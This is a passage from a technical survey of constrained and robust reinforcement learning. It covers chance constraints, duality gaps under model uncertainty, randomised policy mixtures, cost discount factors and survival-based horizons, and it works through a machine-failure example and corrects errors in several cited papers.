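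Allowing some failures can also make certain failure optimal on some runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one decision. One action has a cost of 0 and always leads to an unsafe state. The other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected cost takes the second action only half the time, and the remaining runs are certain to fail.

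They propose minimising the cost of safe runs alone. Always taking the costly action is then equally good, and it raises the probability of safety to 0.5. They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target with probability 0.6. Under the standard policy, the robot gave up on some deliveries and took a long, safe route for the rest. With the new objective, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. They see no problem with the standard approach when a violation is reversible, such as a room that reaches 26 °C instead of 23, but they object when it is irreversible, as in a plane crash, where any fuel the airline saved is irrelevant.

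### The case for tolerable risk

The example of the two runs depends on the costs that the designer chose. With wear at 0.01 and a breakdown at 1, a hundred steps of wear are as bad as one breakdown by definition. A designer who disagrees can raise the cost of a breakdown or give breakdowns a separate budget. With a shared discount factor, the problem is still a linear program either way. McMahan notes that allowing randomisation makes expected-cost constraints easy to solve but leaves the other types hard. (A joint chance constraint on unsafe states escapes this only because one extra variable turns it into a limit on an expectation.)

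Perfect safety may also be impossible. Schmid and colleagues observe that, under mild assumptions about the dynamics, a randomly disturbed system has no chance of staying safe for ever. Suppose the operator knows that the machine has a 0.002 probability of failing at each step when it runs slow, as in the previous section, and can again pause it. If every run must be safe, the operator has to pause for ever and earns nothing. With an undiscounted budget of 0.1, the operator can run slow for 52 steps and then pause for good. The machine then has a 9.9 per cent chance of ever failing, and the operator earns 18.1, compared with 19.3 for running slow for ever.

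## Whether a single price per constraint is enough

Most algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning put a price λ on each unit of cost, look for the policy with the best priced score, R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), and then adjust the price, rather than searching directly among the policies that meet the budget. In the game against a price-setting opponent, the opponent therefore moves first. A feasible policy has a cost of at most d, so its priced score is never below its reward. At any price, then, the best priced score is at least the reward of the best feasible policy. The dual value is the minimum of this best score over all prices, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best feasible reward.

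We can see when the gap is zero by plotting each policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. A price of λ corresponds to a straight line of slope λ resting on top of all the points, and the dual value is the lowest height at which such a line can cross the budget. If the upper edge of the points is straight or bulges upwards, some line touches it at the budget, and there is no gap. If the edge dips there, the lowest line rests on points on either side of the budget and passes above the edge in between, leaving a gap.

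With a single known model and a shared discount factor, reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures form a polytope. The achievable pairs of cost and reward therefore fill a convex polygon, whose upper edge is concave. For the machine with both discount factors at 0.95, this edge is a straight line from always slow (cost 0, reward 20) to always fast (cost 0.168, reward 33.6). Its slope is 81, and its height at a budget of 0.1 is 28.1, which is both the dual value and the best feasible reward. At a price of 81, the 55 per cent mixture is therefore at least tied for best.

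This argument can fail when the dynamics are uncertain, and *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* identifies the step that fails. Under one model, reward and priced cost combine into a single reward per step, whose total is linear in a single occupancy measure. Under an uncertainty set, the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost. The priced score is then a sum of terms from different models, and no single occupancy measure describes it.

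### When uncertainty does no harm

Some robust problems have no gap. If the machine's failure probability p can be anything up to 0.02, 0.02 is the worst case for both reward and cost under every policy, so the robust problem is the ordinary one with p = 0.02. With both discount factors at 0.95 and a budget of 0.1, the price is 31 and the best reward is 23.1.

The worst models can differ without causing a gap. They differ for the earlier machine with a pollution budget of 0.09 at γ_c = 0.9, but there is no gap because its stationary policies form a curve that bulges upwards. The best stationary policy within the budget runs fast at 90 per cent of steps and has a worst-case reward of 28.3. At a price of 69, it is the only optimal stationary policy. Pricing works better here than in the ordinary problem, where the right mixture only tied with the others.

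### A two-state problem with a gap

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that a gap can occur, with a two-state example. Each run starts in s₀. Action a₀ keeps the run in s₀, while action a₁ keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it to s₁. The run always returns to s₀ from s₁. Each step in s₀ earns a reward of 1, and each step in s₁ earns no reward but adds 1 to a second score, which must reach a threshold ρ. The discount factor is 0.5, and p can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

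If p were known, the discounted time in the two states would always add up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A policy with a second score of v would earn a reward of 2 − v, which is a straight line. When p is uncertain, the two worst cases are at opposite ends of the range. Reward is lowest when a₁ leaves s₀ often (p = 0.25), and the second score is lowest when it rarely does (p = 0.75). For a stationary policy that takes a₁ with probability x, the worst cases are

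reward = 4/(2 + 0.75x) and second score v = 2x/(8 + x).

Eliminating x gives a reward of (2 − v)/(1 + v). This curve sags below the straight line between its ends.

With the threshold at 0.1, the best feasible stationary policy takes a₁ just often enough to reach it, with x = 8/19 (about 0.42), and earns 19/11 (about 1.727). A price on the second score adds λ(v − 0.1) to the reward. The best priced score is lowest at λ = 27/11 (about 2.45).

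| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case second score | Priced score at λ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never a₁ | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| a₁ with probability 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| Always a₁ | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The dual value is 1.755 and the gap is 0.027, or 1.6 per cent of the best feasible reward. No other threshold gives a noticeably larger gap with these numbers.

The paper instead gives a gap of 21/22 at a threshold of 1, which is wrong. No policy can reach that threshold, because the worst-case second score never exceeds 2/9. At that threshold, the formula for the best policy gives a₁ a probability of 8. The printed gap also puts the constrained optimum above the dual value, which is always impossible. The theorem still holds, because the same formulas give a real gap at any threshold between 0 and 2/9.

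The loss of 1.6 per cent matters less than the failure to find the policy. At every price, the best stationary policy is either never or always to take a₁. One misses the threshold completely and the other overshoots it by a factor of more than two. The best feasible policy is not even tied for best at any price, so an algorithm that solves the priced problem exactly will never return it. (The paper is careful to add that a gap does not rule out success for algorithms that adjust policy and price together, since these may settle on a policy that is not the exact solution at any price.)

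### Drawing one policy at the start

A year before that example appeared, Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* how to remove the gap by enlarging the set of policies. Before each run, the decision-maker draws one deterministic policy at random from a list and follows it to the end. The score of this mixed policy is the average of the listed policies' scores, each under its own worst model. This average is linear in the drawing probabilities, so the plot of cost against reward is convex again. The gap is then zero, provided some mixed policy satisfies the constraints by some margin.

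In the two-state problem, suppose we draw "never a₁" with probability 0.55 and "always a₁" with probability 0.45. The second score is 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.1, which meets the threshold. The reward is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.455 = 1.755, which equals the dual value.

If the model were known, the draw would gain nothing, because some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. Here that policy depends on p, taking a₁ with probability 0.42 if p is 0.75 and 0.37 if p is 0.25. A decision-maker who does not know p cannot tell which of these two policies to use, but the draw has the same occupancy measure as the right one in either case.

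Scoring each policy by its own worst model is also conservative, because it allows the model to depend on which policy is drawn. If a single model had to be fixed before the draw, the mixed policy would do at least as well on both reward and constraint.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* objects that this changes the problem, because the usual definition allows every stationary randomised policy but does not allow drawing a policy at random at the start. The two sets of policies differ, and neither is always better. For the polluting machine, drawing "always fast" with probability 0.9 and "always slow" otherwise uses the same pollution budget as running fast at 90 per cent of steps, but gives a worst-case reward of 28.1 instead of 28.3. Drawing from a list that can include randomised policies would be at least as good as either, and the proof of zero gap would still hold.

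Whether such a draw is acceptable for safety depends on what the budget is for. The difficulty arises in the ordinary machine even without model uncertainty. Choosing "always fast" for 60 per cent of runs and "always slow" for the rest has the same average cost and reward as the 55 per cent mixture of speeds. But under the stationary mixture every run begins with an expected cost of 0.1, whereas after the draw the operator knows that the next run's expected cost is either 0 or 0.168. If it is 0.168, the operator knowingly runs a policy that breaks the budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single policy from the list may violate the constraints when used consistently, and that mixing can produce a large variance when resources are limited.

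Drawing a policy at random is probably harmless for a fleet of delivery vans that makes thousands of short trips and has a yearly allowance for scratches, because the owner cares about the average over all the trips. A power station will run only once, for forty years, so its policy is drawn only once, and a 45 per cent chance of drawing one that meets the requirement is a poor substitute for meeting it. The mixed policy in the two-state problem has this defect if the second score stands for a minimum level of service, because 55 per cent of runs provide no service.

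### Why greedy dynamic programming fails

A right price exists again when policies can be mixed, but an algorithm still has to find the best policy at each price. Zhang and colleagues set this up as a repeated game in which one player chooses the best policy for the current price and the other adjusts the price with a standard online learning method. The resulting mixed policy picks at random, with equal probability, from all the policies chosen so far. With common online methods, the number of rounds needed to bring the estimated gap below ω grows as 1/ω².

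The first player has the harder task. In ordinary and robust MDPs, dynamic programming solves such problems greedily, by taking the maximising action in the Bellman equation at each state. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the priced robust problem, no update can in general both make greedy choices optimal and converge to the correct priced value of every policy at every price, with the error shrinking by a factor of γ at each repetition.

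Their counterexample shows why, once a sign error in the price term is corrected. The discount factor is 0.95 and the price is 1. A run that reaches s₁ stays there, and at each step the decision-maker can earn either 1 of reward and 1 of the second score, or 2 of reward and none of the second score. Both choices are worth 2 per step, for a discounted total of 40. In s₀, the decision-maker takes an action that earns 1 of each and moves to s₁ with a probability between 0.9 and 1.

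With the first choice in s₁, both scores are 20 from either state, so the combined value of s₀ is also 40. With the second choice, nature lowers the reward from s₀ by delaying the move to s₁, where rewards are high, and lowers the second score by hastening that move. The worst cases are 38.9 for the reward and 1 for the second score, so the combined value of s₀ is only 39.9. A greedy update in s₀ uses the combined value of s₁, which is 40 under either choice, so it misses this difference. To detect it, the update would have to track the two scores separately, and then it could no longer rank actions by a single number.

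Zhang and colleagues also identify an exception. Under contamination, with a fixed small probability β, nature replaces the nominal transition with any other. Suppose there is a fail state that no run can leave, where the reward and the second score are both zero, and that neither can be negative elsewhere. The fail state is then the worst destination for both scores, so the same model is worst for both. The priced problem becomes an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1 − β), and greedy dynamic programming solves it.

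### A gap without any model uncertainty

Pricing can also fail when the model is known exactly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove this for their peak-cost recursion. Their example has one working state and a discount factor of 0.9. Stopping earns 4, has zero cost and ends the run. Continuing earns 8, has a cost of 0.5 and leads back to the same state. The limit on the peak cost is 0.4.

If a stationary policy stops with probability q at each step, the recursion gives a peak cost of (1 − q)/2, and the expected reward is (8 − 4q)/(0.1 + 0.9q). The policy meets the limit only if q is at least 0.2, so the best feasible reward is 25.7. At a price of 152, always continuing and always stopping both have a priced score of 64.8, which is the dual value. (The published proof gives the price as −152, a sign error that does not affect the result.) The duality gap is therefore 39.1, which is larger than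 the best feasible reward.

Under an ordinary budget on discounted cost, the same machine would have no gap. Each further step of continuing would add the same reward per unit of cost, so the plot would be a straight line. A peak cost counts only the worst step. After continuing for one step, a run has already incurred its peak of 0.5, and it can go on earning 8 per step without raising that peak. A policy that might stop at any step gives up most of this benefit, so the curve sags far below a straight line. Even when the model is known, pricing therefore needs a constraint that is linear in the occupancy measure.

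Choosing a policy at random at the start of each run also closes this gap. Always continuing in 80 per cent of runs and stopping at once in the rest gives an average peak of 0.4 and an average reward of 64.8. But such a random choice can suit a safety limit badly, since the peak is certain to be 0.5 in 80 per cent of runs. The best stationary policy is hardly safer, because it also continues at the first step with probability 0.8. If the peak had to stay below 0.4 on every run, the only permissible policy would be to stop at once, for a reward of 4.

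### Searching for the best attainable target

Several methods avoid prices. The epigraph form turns the objective into one more constraint. For a target reward z, it finds the policy that minimises the largest of the shortfall from z and the constraint violations. If this minimum is zero or less, some feasible policy earns at least z, so the target can be raised. Otherwise it must be lowered. Bisection on z then finds the best feasible reward.

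This reformulation is exact. In the two-state problem, a target of 1.75 is slightly too high, and the best compromise misses both the target and the threshold by about 0.0065. The search therefore lowers the target and converges to 1.727 and the policy with x = 0.42, which no price could produce.

The hard part is minimising the largest shortfall for a given target. The epigraph paper did this by following the gradient of whichever shortfall was largest. According to an erratum since added to the paper, its proof of near-optimality contains an error and the main result is incorrect. The proof replaced a set of gradients with all their averages, which can give a different answer. For example, if the only gradients are −1 and 1, each shows a direction of improvement, but their average is zero and shows none.

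*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the method gets stuck. The example has three states, two actions and two possible transition models. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always taking the first. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, because a change that lowers the cost under one model raises it under the other. If the method starts at the worse policy and takes small enough steps, it never escapes.

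They also prove that no choice of steps can fix this in general. Finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP and deciding whether any stationary policy is feasible are both NP-hard, even if nature chooses separately for each state and action from a short list of transitions. These problems are hard even though the worst-case value of any given policy is easy to compute. The result covers problems with several constraints.

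The same paper gives two conditions under which gradient methods do succeed. One is that each policy has a unique worst transition model. An ordinary constrained MDP meets this condition because it has only one model. The other is that among the worst models for each policy, one gives the highest cost for every action in every state. The bound on the number of steps is then polynomial but far from practical, because it grows as 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.9.

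### Minimising the larger of two quantities

Ganguly and colleagues object to the bisection on practical grounds. It has to solve a whole robust problem for each target, and it relies on accurate estimates, since one wrong answer can discard the half of the range that contains the optimum. With the objective written as a cost J(π) between 0 and H = 1/(1 − γ), the surrogate that they minimise instead is

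max{ J(π)/K, largest constraint violation },

where K is a large number that the designer chooses.

Minimising the surrogate nearly solves the original problem. The best feasible policy violates no constraints, so its surrogate value is J/K, which is at most H/K. The policy that minimises the surrogate has a value no higher than that, so its objective is at least as good as that of the best feasible policy, and its violation is at most H/K. Setting K = 2H/ε keeps the violation within ε.

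In the two-state problem, if the objective is 2 minus the reward, H = 2 and ε = 0.01, then K is 400. The policy that solves the surrogate takes a₁ with probability 0.418, earns a reward of 1.729 and misses the threshold by 0.0007. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the same surrogate for robust peak costs.

Ganguly and colleagues assume that the best policy leaves a margin, and they tighten the constraint by that margin to remove the remaining violation. This is a strong assumption, because the best policy uses its whole budget and leaves no margin in both the machine example and the two-state problem. Without a known margin, their guarantee allows a violation of up to ε and needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

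Both iteration bounds are hard to reconcile with the hardness result. The surrogate is a problem of the type that Kitamura and colleagues prove NP-hard, and Ganguly and colleagues state that their analysis applies wherever an algorithm can compute worst-case values. Those values are easy to compute in the NP-hard cases. Unless P = NP, the bounds must either fail for some problems or contain an unstated factor that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The argument for the surrogate's solution still holds, but no efficient method is guaranteed to find that solution.

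### Rectified policy optimisation

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* proposes a third method, which keeps a running target for the reward and follows one rule at each iteration:

- If the policy misses a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, improve that constraint.
- If it meets the constraints but its reward is more than δ below the target, improve the reward.
- If it meets both, record the policy and set the target to its reward.

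An earlier method without a target switched between improving the reward and repairing constraints. Near the edge of the feasible set, it could oscillate and lose the best feasible policy it had found. Keeping a record of that policy prevents the loss.

After T iterations, the reward of the recorded policy falls short of the best by at most a term of order 1/√T plus a term of order c. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between any two of its models at the same state and action. The guarantee assumes that every policy visits every state often enough under its worst model. More iterations shrink only the first term. The tolerance δ also contains a term of order c, so the policy may violate its constraints by a similar amount.

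The first version of the paper left out the term in c. Public comments during peer review pointed out the mistake, a bound that failed for negative values, and the authors corrected it. For the machine with a failure probability of up to 0.02, c is 0.02. In the two-state problem it is 0.5, but the worst-case rewards span only 0.55, so the guarantee is probably very weak there. Some error of this kind is expected, because an efficient method whose error always shrank to zero would solve the NP-hard cases.

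## How the constraint's discount factor changes how cautious the policy is

The constraint discount factor γ_c sets how much a late failure counts. In the stopping-time interpretation, a clock stops with probability 1 − γ_c after each step. A budget of 0.1 lets one run in ten fail before the clock stops, and failures after that point don't count toward the budget.

A higher γ_c gives more weight to later costs. If costs are never negative, this cannot lower a policy's discounted cost, so with a fixed budget, raising γ_c can rule out policies but never make new ones feasible. For example, every policy that is feasible at γ_c = 0.99 is also feasible at 0.9, but the reverse may not hold.

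### A fixed budget and a longer clock

For a policy that runs fast with the same probability q at every step, the budget d requires

pq ≤ d(1 − γ_c)/(1 − dγ_c).

The table applies this to the machine with d = 0.1. The reward discount factor stays at 0.95.

| γ_c | Average clock, in steps | Largest constant share of fast steps | Reward | Chance of failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% | 33.6 | 63% |
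| 0.95 | 20 | 55% | 28.1 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 11% | 21.8 | 11% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 20.2 | 1.1% |

The stated limit is the same in every row, but the actual chance of failure within 100 steps varies by a factor of almost 60. A designer who reuses the reward's discount factor as γ_c without thinking about it is therefore making a choice that greatly affects safety.

Many designers set the budget by multiplying an acceptable rate of harm per step by 1/(1 − γ_c), the discounted number of steps in an endless run, so the budget rises with γ_c. In experiments on safe exploration, Ma and colleagues converted a limit of 10 per cent on the rate of dangerous actions into a limit of 10 on discounted cost, which corresponds to γ_c = 0.99.

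With this rescaling, raising γ_c no longer makes the policy more cautious. Suppose that a failed machine could be repaired at once, so that failures could recur, and that the operator accepts 0.005 failures per step. The discounted cost is pq/(1 − γ_c) and the budget is 0.005/(1 − γ_c), so the largest constant share of fast steps is 50 per cent at every γ_c. For the original machine, which can fail only once, raising γ_c loosens the rescaled constraint. The share is 52 per cent at γ_c = 0.9, 55 per cent at 0.95 and 99 per cent at 0.99. At 0.999 the budget is 5, which is more than the machine's largest possible cost. Rescaling is therefore suitable for harms that recur, but a limit on the chance of a single disaster should stay fixed.

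A limit on discounted cost can also replace a limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) separates the difference between the two into a tail error and a discount bias. The tail error, which is the discounted cost after those steps, makes the discounted limit stricter. The discount bias, which is the amount that discounting removes from costs within those steps, makes it looser. The paper gives what it describes as a heuristic argument that the discounted limit is the more conservative of the two.

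Whether the discounted cost is above or below the true chance of failure depends on whether the tail adds more than the bias removes. For the machine that always runs fast at γ_c = 0.95, with 20 steps of interest, the tail adds 0.049 and the bias removes 0.063, so the discounted cost of 0.168 is slightly below the true chance of failure, 0.182. The paper also appeals to the common view that shorter horizons reduce the effect of model errors. This is true in absolute terms. If p is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the discounted cost of always running fast rises by 0.078 at γ_c = 0.9 and by 0.17 at 0.99. But at 0.9, the constraint already allowed the operator to run fast all the time.

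### A price that drifts

The shares in the table are the best constant ones. If γ_c differs from γ_r, the operator can do better by changing speed over time. As Wachi and colleagues note, a priced cost combines with the reward into a single discounted return when the two factors are equal. When they differ, the priced score is

Σ γ_r^t E[ r_t − λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t c_t ] + λd.

At step t, the weight on cost relative to reward is therefore λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t. This weight rises over time if γ_c is larger than γ_r and falls if it is smaller.

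At γ_c = 0.99 the price rises by 4.2 per cent a step. With a budget of 0.1, the right starting price is 51.5. For the same reason as in the original price game, one more fast step before running slow for ever is worth taking as long as the price is below 81, which it reaches at the twelfth step. The best policy is to run fast for 11 steps, run fast with probability 0.04 at the twelfth, and then run slow for ever. It earns 26.7, against 21.8 for a policy with a constant 11 per cent share of fast steps. It is also safer in the long run, since its chance of ever failing is about 10.5 per cent, while the constant-share policy is certain to fail eventually.

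At γ_c = 0.9 a budget of 0.1 does not restrict the operator at all, so take a budget of 0.05. The price now starts at 97.2 and falls by 5.3 per cent a step. Running slow for six steps and then fast for ever has a discounted cost of

0.9⁶ × 0.092 = 0.049,

which is within the budget. This policy earns 30.0, against 27.7 for the best constant share, which is 52 per cent. (Running fast with probability 0.23 at the sixth step uses up the remaining budget and raises the reward to 30.1.) Failure is certain eventually, but the policy has pushed it far enough into the future that the constraint barely counts it.

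If both discount factors are 0.95, the penalty for failure stays at 81 and the timing of fast running doesn't affect the score. With a budget of 0.1, the operator can run the machine fast for 14 steps, run it fast with probability 0.74 at the fifteenth, and then run it slow for ever. Another policy is to run it slow for ten steps, fast with probability 0.88 at the eleventh, and then fast for ever. Both policies use exactly the budget and earn 28.1, the same as the 55 per cent mixture. The ordinary constrained MDP therefore ranks them equally, even though the machine has a 14 per cent chance of ever failing under the first policy and is certain to fail eventually under the second.

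### Plans that look different later

When the two discount factors differ, an operator who re-solves the problem at every step with a fresh budget never carries out the original plan. At γ_c = 0.99, the plan always begins with a fast step, so the operator runs fast forever, at a discounted cost of 0.50, five times the budget. At γ_c = 0.9 and a budget of 0.05, the plan always begins with a slow step, so the operator runs slow forever and never reaches the profitable part of the plan.

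The remedy is to carry over what remains of the original budget, rescaled to the current step. After six slow steps at γ_c = 0.9, the remaining budget is 0.05/0.9⁶, or 0.094, which is enough to run fast forever. With this rescaled budget, the original plan remains optimal.

Someone who joins the process at the seventh step may not accept that arithmetic, because the designer promised a discounted failure cost of 0.05 and the machine's is now 0.092. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) formalises this objection by requiring the expected discounted cost from the present onward to stay below a threshold for the current state, after every history that the policy can reach. It uses one discount factor for reward and cost, but the requirement also makes sense with separate ones.

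With a threshold of 0.05 for the working machine, the delayed policy breaks the requirement after one slow step, when its onward cost is already 0.054. Running fast on a constant 52 per cent of steps satisfies the requirement, because the onward cost of a working machine is then always 0.05. The requirement prevents the operator from postponing risk, but the machine is still certain to fail eventually under the constant share.

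### What is known about two discount factors

The machine's switches between its two speeds are examples of a general pattern. Feinberg and Shwartz developed the theory, and *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) reviews it. In a model with finitely many states and actions, suppose a policy maximises a sum of returns with different discount factors. After some finite step, the policy takes only actions that are also optimal for the return with the largest factor alone. If several actions qualify, it chooses among them using the return with the next largest factor.

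The proof compares the smallest loss that a wrong action can cause in the return with the largest discount factor against the most that the other returns could gain from that action. Relative to the loss, the possible gain shrinks at each step by the ratio of the discount factors, so it eventually becomes too small to compensate. For the priced machine at γ_c = 0.99, cost has the largest factor, and a single fast step causes a loss of 0.515 at the starting price, while the reward can vary by at most 13.6. With these values, the formula in Carmon's review guarantees slow running from step 80 onward, although the operator switches after 11 or 12 steps. For γ_c = 0.9 and a budget of 0.05, reward has the larger factor, and the formula guarantees fast running from step 48.

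*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* extends the pattern to problems with constraints, and its bound on randomisation explains why each of the machine's policies mixes speeds at only one step. The bound is useful even with a single discount factor. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a stationary policy then needs at most one extra action per constraint, but a stationary policy that randomises may have to do so at every step indefinitely. An operator who has to justify each random choice would prefer the policy that randomises only once.

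Shwartz shows in *Death and Discounting* that a sum of returns with different discount factors describes a process with partial information and not, in general, one with several time scales. Two factors therefore don't necessarily represent, say, a machine with a short working life and a company with a long one. Feinberg and Shwartz do give cases where the factors have separate origins. For example, production costs may fall geometrically as methods improve, at a rate unrelated to the interest rate.

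In the machine example, suppose that after each step there is a probability of 0.1 that failures stop counting towards the cost from then on. If the operator could tell when this happened, the obvious policy would be to run slow until then and fast afterwards. No failure would count against the budget, and the reward would be 28.9. Under the discounted criterion, the operator has to choose speeds without knowing whether failures still count. The only policy with no counted cost is then to run slow forever, which gives a reward of 20.

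*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard with constraints and several discount factors, because this includes deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start (the Hamiltonian cycle problem). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* sets out the basic construction for policies that do not randomise. Each of the network's N points becomes a state, each link becomes an action, and leaving the starting point earns a reward of 1. A policy that returns every m steps is worth 1/(1 − γ^m). Constraints that fix this value at 1/(1 − γ^N) therefore force the policy to return after exactly N steps, which it can do only by visiting every point.

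With a single discount factor, a randomised policy can satisfy the constraint by mixing short and long returns. At γ = 0.5, returning after 2 steps a third of the time and after 4 steps otherwise gives the same average of γ^m, where m is the return time, as always returning after 3. The problem is then no longer hard, because a linear program can check feasibility. A second discount factor rules out such mixtures. At γ = 0.25, the average is 0.023 for the mixture and 0.016 for always returning after 3 steps. Only a constant return time can match the required values at both factors, and a stationary policy can achieve that only by following a Hamiltonian cycle.

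The difficulty comes from requiring the policy to be stationary. If the policy may change over time, linear programming gives approximate solutions, and for one reward and one cost *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for an optimal policy. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* allows only stationary policies without randomisation and finds them by mixed integer programming, which is similar to linear programming but slower, and requires some variables to be whole numbers. Such policies are easy to explain and carry out, but for the machine at γ_c = 0.99 the only feasible one is to run slow forever, which earns 20, while the policy that switches earns 26.7.

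### A budget that grows while nobody spends it

Discounting weakens even a constraint that every run must satisfy. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) requires the discounted cost to stay within a budget almost surely, and adds the remaining budget z to the state. After each step, z is updated by subtracting the cost and dividing by γ_c, the same rule that Wachi and colleagues use for per-step limits. The learner receives the ordinary reward while z is at least zero and a large penalty once it is negative. With an infinite penalty, the best policy satisfies the budget on every run. In practice the penalty must be finite, but the solution approaches the exact one as the penalty grows. The method changes only the environment, so it works with any standard learning algorithm. A policy trained with many starting budgets can be used for all of them.

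If the operator avoids all cost, the remaining budget z grows by a factor of 1/γ_c at each step. At γ_c = 0.9, a budget of 0.1 exceeds 1, the cost of a failure, after 22 steps. The operator can therefore run slow for 22 steps and then run fast forever. Every run then ends in a failure but still satisfies the constraint, because a failure at step 22 or later has a discounted cost of at most 0.098. The reward is 24.4, compared with 20 if the machine is never allowed to fail.

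The wait is 45 steps at γ_c = 0.95 and 230 at 0.99. For runs shorter than the wait, the constraint does forbid all failures. For longer runs, "with probability one" refers to a discounted total that no longer has much to do with whether the machine breaks. A policy that sees z can also learn to become bolder as it grows, so an engineer who tests only the first few steps would observe the policy at its most careful. (Only a factor of exactly 1 stops the growth.)

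### Nature's entropy: the effect in reverse

Robust control with an entropy limit has its own second discount factor. Write γ_e for the factor that discounts the relative entropy nature uses, and h_t for the amount it uses at step t. Nature then minimises

Σ γ_r^t E[ r_t + θ(γ_e/γ_r)^t h_t ].

The penalty on distortion changes over time, as the penalty on cost did, but it applies to nature rather than the operator. If γ_e is larger than γ_r, the penalty grows, so nature distorts less and the operator becomes less cautious. Raising the discount factor on entropy therefore has the opposite effect to raising the one on cost, which makes the operator more cautious later.

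*Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) studies the case γ_e = 1. Under commitment, the decision-maker and nature each choose a complete plan at the start and never revise it. When γ_e = 1, the effective penalty on distortion at date t is θ/γ_r^t, which grows without limit, so nature's distortion of each new step shrinks to zero. When γ_e = γ_r, the decision-maker's concern for robustness lasts.

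On the machine, an operator with θ = 6 and γ_e = 0.95 runs slow for ever, because θ is below the switching value of 7.0. With γ_e = 1 and the same θ, the operator runs slow for the first 14 steps and fast for ever after. (The effective price passes 7.0 after only four steps. The operator waits longer because the future now looks better, so a failure would lose more.)

The fading has a statistical cause. If total undiscounted entropy is finite, any law of large numbers that holds under nature's model also holds under the nominal one, so nature cannot permanently change how often events happen. Suppose a repairable machine runs fast forever and nature raises its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02, which adds 0.004 of entropy at every step. The total is infinite without discounting, but 0.08 at γ_e = 0.95. A designer who fears that the true failure rate is permanently higher than the estimate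 therefore needs to discount entropy.

Hansen and Sargent give two reasons to accept γ_e = 1 anyway. Much of robust control assumes it, and it makes the problem manageable when the decision-maker has to infer hidden states from signals. The plan chosen at the start then has a step-by-step form, which is not available with γ_e = γ_r. In a companion paper, they keep the lasting concern, but beliefs about the hidden states become somewhat inconsistent over time.

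### Why contamination shortens the horizon and adds caution

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their study of contamination that a smaller discount factor increases robustness, whereas in the table above a smaller γ_c made the operator reckless. The results differ because the constraints limit different things.

Zhang and colleagues require a second score, which is never negative, to stay above a floor. Contamination with probability β reduces the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − β), because in the worst case it sends the run to the fail state. The shorter horizon lowers every policy's score, which makes the floor harder to reach. It would make a ceiling on cost easier to satisfy, because it also lowers every policy's cost.

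The machine allows an exact comparison, because its budget can take either form. Let U be the expected discounted number of steps for which the machine is working. For any policy,

(1 − γ_c)U = 1 − γ_c C,

where C is the discounted failure cost. At γ_c = 0.95, a ceiling of 0.1 on C is therefore the same constraint as a floor of 18.1 on U, and both allow a constant share of 55 per cent. Now let nature break the machine with probability β = 0.002 at any step, slow or fast. The shortened factor is 0.95 × 0.998 = 0.948.

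| Constraint | Largest constant share of fast steps |
|---|---|
| Either form, nominal model | 55% |
| Floor of 18.1 on working time, factor shortened to 0.948 | 35% |
| Ceiling of 0.1 on failure cost, factor shortened to 0.948 | 57% |
| Ceiling of 0.1 on failure cost, nature's failures included, factor 0.95 | 35% |

The last row is the correct robust version of the upper limit. Each failure caused by nature ends the run sooner and also adds a cost of 1. Lowering the discount factor accounts only for the early end, so it makes the policy more cautious when the constraint is a lower limit on something good, but less cautious when it is an upper limit on something bad.

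Zhang and colleagues add that the designer must set the threshold, and test the policy, with the original discount factor. The protection comes from requiring the old level of performance over the new, shorter horizon. Recalculating the floor with the factor of 0.948 would lower it from 18.1 to 17.4, and the operator could again run fast at 57 per cent of steps.

### Letting violations shorten the horizon

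A recent proposal replaces the separate cost clock with one that speeds up when the policy does something wrong. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each state and action a continuation probability α, which is 1 if nothing is wrong and lower if the action violates a limit. A violation multiplies both the present reward and the discount factor by α:

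r becomes αr, and γ becomes γα.

The stop is part of the model and need not correspond to a physical breakdown. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this is the same as a constrained problem with a random stopping time. The policy maximises the reward at that time, which counts only if the run has survived, and must keep the probability of survival above a chosen level.

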